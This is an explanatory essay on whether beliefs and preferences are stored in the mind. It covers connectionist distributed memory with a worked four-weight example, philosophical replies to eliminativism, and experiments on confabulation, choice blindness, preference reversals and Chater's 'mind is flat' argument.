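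A very simple memory shows how facts can be spread out and separable at once. It consists of four weights, and each question reaches it as a *cue* of four numbers:

- "Dogs have fur": *k*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- "Cats have gills": *k*<sub>2</sub> = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- "Fish have fins": *k*<sub>3</sub> = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

The right answers are +1 for the true statements about dogs and fish and −1 for the false one about cats. To store a fact, the memory multiplies the cue by the answer and adds the result to its weights. After all three, the weights are

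$$w = k_1 - k_2 + k_3 = (0.5,\ 1.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5).$$

To answer a question, the memory multiplies each number in the cue by the matching weight and adds up the results. For dogs this gives (0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The same calculation gives −1 for gills and 1 for fins. Connectionists call this way of storing facts *superpositional*, because the facts lie on top of one another in the same weights.

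No weight belongs to just one fact. If an engineer sets the second weight to zero, all three answers shrink to a quarter of their strength. But if she subtracts *k*<sub>3</sub>, the weights become (0, 1, 0, 1). Every weight has changed, but the answers about fur and gills stay the same, and only the answer about fins becomes 0. Henry could forget about his keys in this way. Each fact has its own *direction*, meaning a particular combination of changes to all the weights.

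The subtraction is clean because the cues are at right angles: multiplying any two of them number by number and adding up gives zero. For the same reason, there is an exact answer to the question that Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless. The memory's answer about dogs is the sum of what each stored fact contributes:

$$w \cdot k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1) - (k_2 \cdot k_1) + (k_3 \cdot k_1) = 1 - 0 + 0.$$

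All four weights took part, and each contains some of the fact about fish, but that fact contributed nothing. The example is only a lookup. Clouseau draws a conclusion from several beliefs at once, and the example doesn't show how a network would do that.

Removing a single answer is harder when cues overlap. Suppose someone asks about "Cats have fleas", which the memory has never learned, using the cue *k*<sub>4</sub> = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2. This overlaps with each of the other cues by 0.5, so the answer is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, a weak "true". Overlap lets a network answer questions nobody has taught it, as Network A did about cats' legs. But if an engineer subtracts half of the flea cue to bring the answer about fleas to 0, all the other answers change too.

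| Weights | Dogs: fur | Cats: gills | Fish: fins | Cats: fleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stored: (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting half the flea cue: (0.25, 1.25, −0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After a corrected edit: (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected edit moves the weights in the only direction at right angles to the other three cues, so the engineer must know all three cues to find it. Four weights have only four independent directions, so once there is a fifth question, any change to the weights alters at least one of the first four answers. The engineer therefore cannot edit the fifth answer by itself.

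Network A is closer to the crowded case. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share half their code, and the sixteen codes vary in only six independent ways, so a single layer of weights could not give each proposition its own direction. With hidden units and about seventy adjustable numbers, the network might still have room to do so, but someone would have to test the trained network to find out. Changing one answer without changing the others would not be enough, because the engineer might have added an exception rather than erased an entry, as with the multiplying circuit. In the four-weight memory, by contrast, subtracting *k*<sub>3</sub> removes exactly what storing the fact added.

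The example also shows that a network can store facts that a reader could not extract from its weights alone. Someone who saw only the weights (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) could not tell that they held three facts, because storing one true statement with those same four numbers as its cue would produce the same weights.

### Whether a belief needs its own part

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the argument at the same point. They took it to assume that whenever the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation in those connections is active too. Their counterexample, as the philosopher Frances Egan describes it, is a very simple distributed network in which one representation can be added or deleted by itself. The four-weight memory is also a counterexample to that assumption.

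Egan's own, more general objection, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), is that Ramsey and colleagues infer "the representation of this proposition has no causal role" from "no separate part represents this proposition". That inference works only if only separate, identifiable structures can be causes, and they never argue for that. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they would be right even if the gene's chemical structure had no special significance in biochemistry. Egan adds that defenders of inner sentences also treat standing beliefs as dispositions, so connectionists are no worse off than Fodor on this point.

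In Egan's view, everyday psychology requires inner states that have meanings and effects, but no particular account of how brains or programs produce them. Children of six or seven attribute beliefs competently, yet no evidence suggests they have opinions about whether causes must be separate structures. Egan's position still rules out beliefs in a robot whose limbs Martians move by remote control, however human its behaviour.

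Egan seems right that the physical basis of a belief need not be tidy at all. But a gene counts as the cause of a trait because altering the gene alone alters the trait. Similarly, if Henry can lose one belief, something about him must change when he does, even if it is scattered. Egan's argument shows that a belief doesn't need a tidy part, but not that Network A contains anything else that could fill that role.

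Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, tried to identify which beliefs cause an action without looking for a separate part for each belief. On his proposal, which Stich discusses in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause. This is a serious problem because people often have other reasons that would have led them to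 the same result. It would matter less to an investigator who could measure how much each belief contributed in the particular case, as one can in the four-weight memory.

Clark later gave up the demand for causes of this kind. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes him as rejecting the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues that when we say what someone believes, we are commenting on a wide range of her skills. Her knowledge of explosive mines, for example, might depend on many specialised networks, none of which is about mines. The belief would then belong to the whole person rather than to any subsystem.

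This risks counting too many things as believers, including a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table. Clark therefore added that a believer must be able to judge that she has misapplied a concept, and must have conscious experiences involving that concept. Stich replied that his cat surely couldn't make such a judgment, but that his family would insist that it has beliefs.

### Dennett's real patterns

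In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) denies that everyday psychology needs modular parts, though he does not mention Network A. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He printed grids of 900 black and white dots that formed five black bars, with varying amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer if there aren't too many exceptions. Talk of beliefs shortens the description of behaviour in the same way, as it did for the neighbour preparing for a hurricane.

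Dennett then produced the bars another way. He started with dots clustered loosely around five positions, then repeatedly picked small vertical groups of three and gave each group the colour of its majority. This produced sharp edges, although nothing in the process specified bars or edges. Fodor takes the sharp outlines of beliefs as evidence of sharply defined items in the brain. Dennett, like Churchland, suspects that the outlines come from language, when people reduce a complicated inner state to a sentence. On this view, a creature with a memory like Network A's could have beliefs as long as its behaviour was rich enough.

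Dennett thinks beliefs still have causal power, because he holds that finding a predictive regularity is finding a cause. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window may draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changes to its meaning will predict the size of the crowd better than changes to the colour of its lettering.

Dennett's view has a drawback, which is clearest in his example of Ella. Two observers, Brown and Jones, attribute different beliefs and desires to her. Both predict her behaviour well overall, and each treats his failures as noise, but they may disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that, as with Sam the art critic, there may be no further fact about who is right. By the same reasoning, there may be no fact about which desire led Alice to go to her office. He can accept a mind built like Network A because he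 gives up part of what Ramsey and colleagues said people assume. How much he loses by this depends on whether anyone can find an inner difference between an Alice who went for the e-mail and one who went to see her assistant.

### Stich's change of mind

By 1991 Stich had come to doubt the last step of the argument he had helped to write, which goes from "everyday psychology says many false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". He still defended the claim about the network against Clark.

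That step depends on a theory of *reference*, an account of what makes a word pick out a thing. If "belief" refers only to something that fits almost everything people say about beliefs, then a few mistakes in what they say would mean that beliefs don't exist. By the same standard, almost nothing that scientists now posit would exist either. The philosopher William Lycan held instead that the word refers to some inner state that people understand only dimly and that science will eventually describe. In that case hardly any mistake could show that beliefs don't exist, and one might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. The 1990 paper had assumed that the correct theory was somewhere in between.

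Stich came to think that there was no correct theory of reference for such cases. Philosophers test these theories against people's intuitions, but when people imagine scientists replacing the claims of a scientific theory one by one, most reach a point where they can't say whether its terms still refer to anything. So if everyday psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. Even if people did have a clear intuition, Stich could not see why it would matter. There are many other ways of matching words to things that differ only slightly from the usual one, and on which plenty of people would count as believers.

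Stich also came to question what "folk psychology" was. In *What is folk psychology?* (1994), Stich and Ravenscroft argued that philosophers had used the name for several different things, some of which contain no claims and so cannot be false. In his review of Clark, Stich wrote that philosophers, himself included, had been making armchair claims about what ordinary people think about belief, a question only empirical work could settle. In *Replies to Critics* he granted that flourishing branches of psychology, such as research on autism, appear to rely on beliefs and desires, but warned that they might be using a different notion.

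These are good reasons not to conclude that beliefs don't exist, but they concern how to use the word "belief" if memory works like Network A. Someone trying to extract beliefs from such a memory needs to know whether it stores its propositions in separable form, and these reasons don't settle that.

Critics in 1990 doubted that a network of this kind could learn even a few thousand propositions. Language models have removed that doubt. They too use the same weights for many facts, so the question about Network A applies to them on a far larger scale. Researchers can now test it directly by editing one fact in a model and checking which other answers change.

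## 1962 to 2026: experiments on how people explain and keep their preferences

When Alice goes to her office, people assume that a particular desire took her there, and they would normally take her word for which one. Psychologists have tested such reports since the 1960s and have often found them wrong. But a wrong report doesn't show that no particular desire caused the action. Alice might say that she went to check her e-mail when she really went to see her assistant. Even if neither desire moved her that morning, she could have had both for years. So when people in an experiment invent reasons, the result is mainly evidence about their reports. Conclusions about what caused their behaviour, or about what they keep stored, need further argument.

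### Adrenaline and emotion

In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin affects eyesight. They injected most of the students with adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the hands tremble, and the rest with salt water. They told some of those who got adrenaline what it would do, told others nothing about side effects, and told others to expect false ones such as numb feet. Each student then sat in a waiting room with an actor, who either fooled around with paper planes or got angry about an insulting questionnaire.

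Schachter and Singer thought that bodily arousal is much the same in every emotion, and that people work out what they feel by looking for its cause. If so, a student who attributes his pounding heart to the injection needs no other explanation, but one who doesn't know about the adrenaline should conclude from the actor's behaviour that he himself is happy or angry. Chater later cited the experiment in arguing that people make up their feelings in the moment.

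The students who didn't know what to expect felt happier beside the cheerful actor than those who knew. They should also have felt happier than the students who got salt water, but the evidence for that was poor. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) points out that Schachter, writing with Ladd Wheeler, called those differences borderline at best. The two had run a follow-up in which people watched a funny film after an injection of adrenaline, salt water or a sedative. Observers rated the adrenaline group as slightly more amused than the salt-water group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

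Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo, and separately Christina Maslach, argued in 1979 that people usually interpret unexplained arousal as unpleasant. *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion* (Winton, Putnam and Krauss, 1984) questioned the assumption, shared by all three and by Schachter and Singer, that arousal is the same whatever the emotion. The study analysed data from 20 of the male students who viewed a set of 25 slides. Their hearts sped up at very pleasant pictures and slowed down at unpleasant ones, while their skin conductance rose most at both extremes. Bodily measurements can therefore provide some information about whether a feeling is good or bad.

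Accounts of whether Schachter and Singer's 1962 adrenaline study has been replicated still conflict. According to *Emotion*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, researchers have replicated the discovery "in dozens of experiments", but according to *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, in the notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, later experimenters could not reproduce it. The two accounts partly concern different claims. In a 1983 review that the textbook cites, Rainer Reisenzein found adequate support only for the weaker claim that arousal left over from something else can intensify an emotion. He found no convincing evidence that people turn unexplained arousal into one emotion or another. The adrenaline study is therefore poor evidence that people improvise their feelings, and it didn't test whether they have lasting desires.

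### Reasons after the fact

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a more general case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

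Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the processes that lead to their judgments. They explain their judgments with a general theory about what makes people like things, so an onlooker with the same theory would give the same explanation. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such tests are unfair. The effect of position can be seen only by comparing many shoppers, but each shopper saw only one row of stockings. A shopper who worked from left to right may also have found the last pair smoother because it came last. She would then be right that it felt smoother but would not know that its position was the reason.

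Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own sensations, evaluations and plans. Their claim was about causes, and they did not deny that a shopper might have had a lasting taste for sheer stockings and reported it correctly.

With a split-brain patient, researchers can know what caused one person's choice. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, after which each half receives only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. Michael Gazzaniga showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's foot on the right, which reached only the left half of his brain, the half that controlled his speech. On the left he showed a snowy scene, which reached only the right half. As Collins recounts in *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, P.S. then had to pick a matching picture for each. His right hand chose a chicken's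 head and his left a shovel. P.S. explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed, and did not mention snow.

Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means giving an invented explanation in good faith. P.S.'s explanation was false, but his choice had a definite inner cause that he couldn't report. The right half of his brain had registered the snow and used it, and anyone who could have read that half would have known better than P.S. why he picked the shovel. That makes his case an odd one to cite against inner causes. In 1977 his researchers also reported asking the right half alone about his ideal job. His left hand spelled out "automobile race" in letter tiles, although he had told them that he wanted to be a draughtsman. P.S. was one patient with a surgically divided brain, so his case can't show how often other people confabulate.

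### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to try to get people with intact brains to confabulate. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected one instead.

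Participants noticed at once in 46 of the 354 swapped trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed somewhat more often when they could take as much time as they liked, but they did no better when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces equally confident, detailed and emotional. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

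Some participants clearly confabulated, giving reasons that could not have been their original ones, such as a woman's dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. But others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. These participants were still drawing on something from their first choice.

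Johansson and colleagues describe a radical reading, on which the similarity between the two sets of reports suggests that people also confabulate about their ordinary choices. The reports could equally be similar because people who are asked why they chose a face look at the one in front of them and list what is attractive about it. They would do this whether or not the face had been swapped, and if it had not, the list might well include what first attracted them. The experiment also could not show that people lack lasting opinions, because it used strangers' faces that they had seen for a few seconds and had no opinion of beforehand.

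### Noticing without saying so

Two studies from 2025 suggest that people miss fewer of the swaps than they appear to. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), by researchers in Tübingen and Zurich, tracked the pupils of people choosing between pictures on a computer, because pupils widen with surprise. In the study, 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 between faces, and the researchers swapped the picture in 8 of 30 trials. The participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and some people later identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time. The researchers concluded that people often notice and keep quiet. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, presumably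 because it is easier to tell such a person about a mistake.

A wider pupil doesn't prove that the person knew about the swap, since a brain can register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. The comparison is also weak for swaps that people reported neither at the time nor later, because only 11 people in the first experiment had any. But whether they knew hardly matters for the question of storage, because a brain can react to the wrong picture only if it has kept some trace of the right one.

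Reluctance to complain cannot be the whole explanation. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, gave 80 people a button for saying that they preferred the other face. In some trials the researchers swapped the faces. In others they made the mouse cursor veer towards the face the participant did not want. In a third set they did both, so the participant still got the preferred face.

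| Cursor | Face the participant received | Share of trials in which they rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Went where they aimed | The one they chose | 1.6% |
| Went where they aimed | The other one | 23% |
| Went astray | The other one | 73% |
| Went astray | The one they chose | 59% |

In the last row, people actively rejected the face they had wanted and were very confident about it, which politeness does not explain. They seem to have inferred their choice from where the cursor went, much as an onlooker would. So when people choose between two strangers' faces, the record of a hand movement can outweigh any record of the preference itself.

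### Voters in Sweden and Argentina

Political opinions are a harder test, because people have had years to form them. Before the 2010 Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that petrol taxes should rise (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet favouring the opposite coalition and stuck it over the original. He then asked them to explain some of their answers, added up the score with them and asked again about their vote.

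The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked for reasons for about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 53% of participants corrected at least one. Retellings, including Collins's, often present the 22% as a share of voters. Nearly all of those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one suspected a trick. Still, 92% of participants endorsed a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale in the direction of the false score, compared with 1.7 points in the control group.

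Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the voters were open to changing sides, while polls put the figure at 10%. The 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and ended with a clear preference. Another 29% left a definite position, and about a third of them switched sides completely while the rest became undecided. That is still remarkable for a ten-minute conversation about taxes and hospitals, but the study measured how people answered right after being deceived, with nobody to argue the other side.

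Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Magicians approached 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed something wrong in 40% of the altered answers they had to justify. None of those who had a candidate switched. In an online version, 3,106 people missed 55% of the altered answers. Of those with altered answers, 5% changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain.

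People in both countries defended policy opinions they had not expressed, but only the Swedes shifted their votes. Some Argentines told the researchers that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. About half of the Swedes whose votes hadn't shifted mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. Votes evidently depend on more than answers to twelve policy questions, and the other influences are harder to change.

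The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they did not correct the alterations. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. However, the online program had moved every altered answer close to the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway.

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two texts is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the effect in such judgments. Wu secretly swapped them, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This is a good reason to doubt that each judgment expresses a settled preference, though comparing two unfamiliar paragraphs is much like comparing two unfamiliar faces.

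### Whether the false choice lasts

If people merely go along with the experimenter, the effect should disappear once the session ends. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose again between the same faces. They became more likely to choose the face that the researchers had falsely told them they preferred, and they rated it as more attractive when they saw it by itself. In another experiment with faces, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the change was gone after a week.

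Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark their views on 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out the marks they were shown, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. A few minutes later, and again after a week, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

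This experiment shows that the attitudes people make up when they confabulate can stay with them. Something in the participants must have changed and stayed changed for a week. It may have been the opinion itself, or a memory of having held the opinion and of the arguments for it. *Self-delivered misinformation* gives some support to the second possibility. Researchers altered people's answers to a questionnaire and later tested their memory of what they had answered. When people had accepted a false answer, they later gave an answer changed in the same direction 68% of the time. They also changed 19% of the answers that the researchers had not altered.

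Choosing may not change preferences when the options are clear. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2025), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with stated odds and paid people according to their decisions. They found no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more. Some preferences also seem impossible to change by experiment. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, grant that no experimental trick would make someone prefer a death sentence. Choice blindness is therefore evidence about weak or new preferences and cannot by itself support a claim about all preferences.

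### Gambles that change places

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in 1971, without deceiving anyone. They offered students pairs of gambles such as these:

- The safe gamble: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky gamble: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In one pair, the safe gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The risky gamble offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students first chose between the gambles in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the risky one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe gamble.

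If a student had a single value in mind for each gamble and consulted it for both tasks, the gamble she chose would also have the higher price. Random mistakes could sometimes break this pattern, but they would do so in both directions, and students rarely chose the risky gamble and then put a higher price on the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds, but give the odds more weight when they choose. The two researchers repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by paying people for careful answers, but it persisted.

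Psychologists call such preferences *constructed*, meaning that people work them out when asked and that the result depends on the question. The reversal is strong evidence against a stored value for each gamble. The students had never seen the gambles before, so a stored value would have been surprising anyway. But they constructed their prices in a regular way, and whatever makes them start from the prize and neglect the odds is presumably there between experiments. An observer who knew about it could predict the reversal, just as one can predict that the chess program will bring out its queen.

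Other famous demonstrations of constructed preference have not held up. In one, half of the people answering an online political survey saw a small American flag in the corner of the screen. The researchers reported that the flag shifted people's attitudes in favour of the Republicans, and that the shift lasted eight months. As Collins notes, the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, found no immediate effect of the flag in 2014, so there was no shift that could have lasted. Eldar Shafir had reported in 1993 that people judging a custody case tend to pick the parent with more striking merits and faults both when asked who should get the child and when asked who should be denied the child. A second round of the project failed to replicate this in 2018.

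### Survey answers that look random

The political scientist Philip Converse raised similar doubts about ordinary opinions in 1964. Researchers at the University of Michigan had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers were a poor guide to their answers two years later. For most policy questions the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else and 0 means that the earlier answer doesn't help predict the later one. For party loyalty it was above 0.7.

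Converse noticed that the correlations were about as high over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlations should have been lower over four years. He suggested that on a question like the one about power and housing, a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. He called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

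Christopher Achen gave a statistical reply in 1975. Suppose that everyone has a real attitude but that each answer is also affected by chance, for example by how a person happens to understand a vague question that day. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the differences between people's answers that comes from the attitude and not from chance. The correlation between two years is then

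$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{reliability} \times \text{stability of the attitude}.$$

If the reliability is 0.4 and the attitude doesn't change, the observed correlation is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, whether the interval is two years or four. Converse took this pattern as a sign that people were answering at random.

Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by asking many questions on the same subject and averaging the answers. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* questions that each have reliability *r*:

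$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Take twenty questions with a reliability of 0.3. In each, attitudes account for 0.3 of the variance (a measure of how widely answers differ) and chance for 0.7. When a researcher adds up twenty answers, a person's attitude pushes all twenty in the same direction, so its share of the variance grows by 20² = 400 times, to 120. The chance effects are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only 20 times, to 14. The reliability of the total, and therefore of the average, is

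$$r_{20} = \frac{120}{120 + 14} = \frac{6}{6.7} \approx 0.90.$$

Averaging five questions would give a reliability of 0.68, and averaging ten would give 0.81. If each question had a reliability of zero, averaging wouldn't raise it, so averaging can't make people appear to have an attitude when nobody has one.

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used American survey data to average people's answers to many questions within broad areas such as economic policy and moral issues. People's positions became steadily more stable as the number of questions grew, and were eventually almost as stable as party loyalty. The averages also predicted people's votes much better than single answers did. This is convincing evidence against the view that most political answers reflect no existing opinion.

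The high correlation between averages is less decisive against Converse's own suggestion that a small group holds firm views while everyone else answers at random. If 30% of people always answered according to a firm left-wing or right-wing view, and the other 70% tossed a coin each time, single answers would again correlate at 0.3. Averages of twenty answers would again correlate at 0.90, because the firm minority would always be at the extremes and the rest always near the middle. So the formula cannot distinguish a public with real but noisy attitudes from a small committed group among coin-tossers. Achen's finding that well-informed and interested people answered almost as inconsistently as everyone else counts against Converse's suggestion, because those are the people who ought to hold firm opinions.

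Stable average answers also don't show whether an opinion is stored. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people usually have many considerations relevant to an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A man asked about public housing might remember a badly run housing estate, a friend who got a cheap flat, and his father's complaints about taxes. If seven in ten of his memories favour public housing and he answers from one at a time, he will support it about 70% of the time. His answers will vary around a steady average, yet none of the memories is an opinion about housing policy. A scanner that read his thoughts as he answered would detect a memory of the flat or the taxes, and researchers would need many readings to learn where he stood.

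### Risk and heredity

In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues tested whether people have a stable attitude to risk by giving 39 measures to 1,507 adults. These included questionnaires about willingness to take risks, questions about how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and games in which they could win money. The questionnaires pointed to a general factor, meaning that people who were cautious by one measure tended to be cautious by the others. This factor also predicted risky habits such as smoking, and it was highly stable in the 109 people who came back after six months.

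The games agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with each other. One reason is that each game gives a noisy result, which averaging over more rounds would improve. But averaging would not make two games measure the same thing, since one may depend on arithmetic and another on patience. A person can therefore have a lasting tendency to take risks without having a fixed exchange rate between risk and reward that they use in every decision. Someone who looked for that exchange rate in the brain during one of the games might find only a method for playing that game.

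Studies that follow people for decades also find considerable stability, including one, cited by Strandberg and colleagues, in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost forty years. Twin studies suggest that the stable differences between people are partly inherited. In 2005 John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing compared American twins' answers to 28 political questions. Identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, generally agreed more than fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers infer a genetic influence from this difference by assuming that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, but critics dispute that assumption.

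Identical twins agree on political questions more than fraternal twins do, which wouldn't happen if people made up their answers from scratch each time. Nobody inherits an opinion about school prayer or nuclear power, but genes might make someone more anxious about disorder, and that anxiety could tilt her answers to dozens of questions, including some she has never considered.

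## 2018: the argument that the mind is flat, and the replies

In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, draws a far stronger conclusion from experiments like these than most psychologists do. He claims that inner beliefs and desires have never guided anyone, any more than guardian angels have. Psychologists who accept that people get their own motives wrong usually assume that the real motives exist. They would say that if Anna Karenina had been a real woman, some beliefs and desires would have made her jump under the train, even if she could not have said which. Chater thinks no such beliefs or desires would have existed, so a brain scanner could not have "read off" any.

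### From a page of x's to an imagined tiger

Chater begins with sight because he regards all thought as an extension of perception. In one experiment, which Collins describes, people read text on a screen while a device tracks their eyes. The computer shows real letters only around the point they are looking at and replaces the rest with x's. The window of real letters can shrink to 10 to 15 characters before people notice anything wrong. They feel they are looking at a full page of text, although almost all of it is x's.

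Chater's explanation is that whenever people wonder about a detail, their eyes jump to it and supply the answer. This happens so quickly that they mistake being able to find the detail for having seen it all along.

But the answer arrives on demand only because something has stored it. When a participant moves her eyes, the computer can fill in the right word because it holds the full text. So the experiment shows that a person has little in mind at any one moment, which is compatible with much more being available to her.

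Chater next asks people to picture a tiger as clearly as they can, count its stripes, and say which way the stripes run on the body and legs. People answer, but Chater thinks they decide these details only when he asks. On a real tiger, the stripes run vertically on the body and circle the hind legs, and the belly is white.

The tiger is better evidence of invention, because no outside text supplies the answers. But anyone who knows what a tiger is will say that it has stripes, and will say so again next year, so people don't invent everything about it. The example counts much more against stored pictures than against stored beliefs, because a stored picture would have a definite number of stripes and a belief that tigers are striped would not.

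Chater extends the argument from tigers to motives by returning to Anna Karenina. Someone who has read the novel can say at once whether she expected the train to kill her, or whether she thought her son would be better off without her. They can't be reporting facts about her mental life, because she is fictional and never had one. A real Anna who survived could have answered just as fast, and she might have been inventing her answers in the same way. Chater can also quickly list reasons for taking the train to London, such as carbon emissions, traffic and parking.

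### The argument in steps

Put together, Chater's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People take in only fragments of a scene at a time. They feel that they see all of it because they can get any detail as soon as they want it.
2. Imagination works in the same way, except that people make the details up.
3. People explain their own actions just as fluently as they explain those of fictional characters, and they can fluently explain choices they never made. So they make up their explanations too.
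4. What people say about their beliefs and preferences is too inconsistent to come from a stable inner source.
5. The brain can work on only one problem at a time, so no hidden beliefs or motives are busy behind conscious thought.
6. Traces of earlier thoughts are enough to explain why a person's behaviour hangs together.
7. So there are no inner beliefs, desires or motives, and no instrument could read them.

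Chater argues that the brain can work on only one problem at a time because of how it computes. Neurons are slow, so solving a hard problem takes whole networks working together, and a network working on one problem can't also work on another. He supports this with an experiment in which people named as many foods and countries as they could. If they had kept searching for countries in the background while naming foods, they should have done better when they were free to switch back and forth. The results showed no evidence of such a search.

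The memory traces are meant to explain why people aren't chaotic even though they improvise. Chater compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier ones. In Collins's summary, the brain works from precedents rather than principles. A chess grandmaster, for example, links the position on the board to traces of the many positions she has seen before, and doesn't look further ahead than other players.

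In a passage that opens Drake and Chater's exchange *The mind is not flat* (2019), Chater writes that using brain imaging to look for mental depths is like peeling layers of paint off a Rembrandt self-portrait to look for inner life. The comparison fits motives that are supposed to lie "deep down". But Chater accepts that people have conscious thoughts and that earlier thoughts leave traces, and his argument does not rule out detecting either with a scanner.

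### Beliefs, witches and chairs

Chater had denied that beliefs exist two decades earlier, for a different reason. Chater (2000), in *Contrary Views*, reviewed a book of essays by Paul and Patricia Churchland and agreed with them that everyday psychology, like alchemy, is a loose collection of half-understood ideas that predicts poorly and hardly improves. But he thought the same was true of what people know about chairs. To say what a chair is, you have to mention sitting, the shape of the human body, what a person can lift and what things cost, which all need explaining too. If this looseness shows that there are no beliefs, it also shows that there are no chairs, tennis or jazz.

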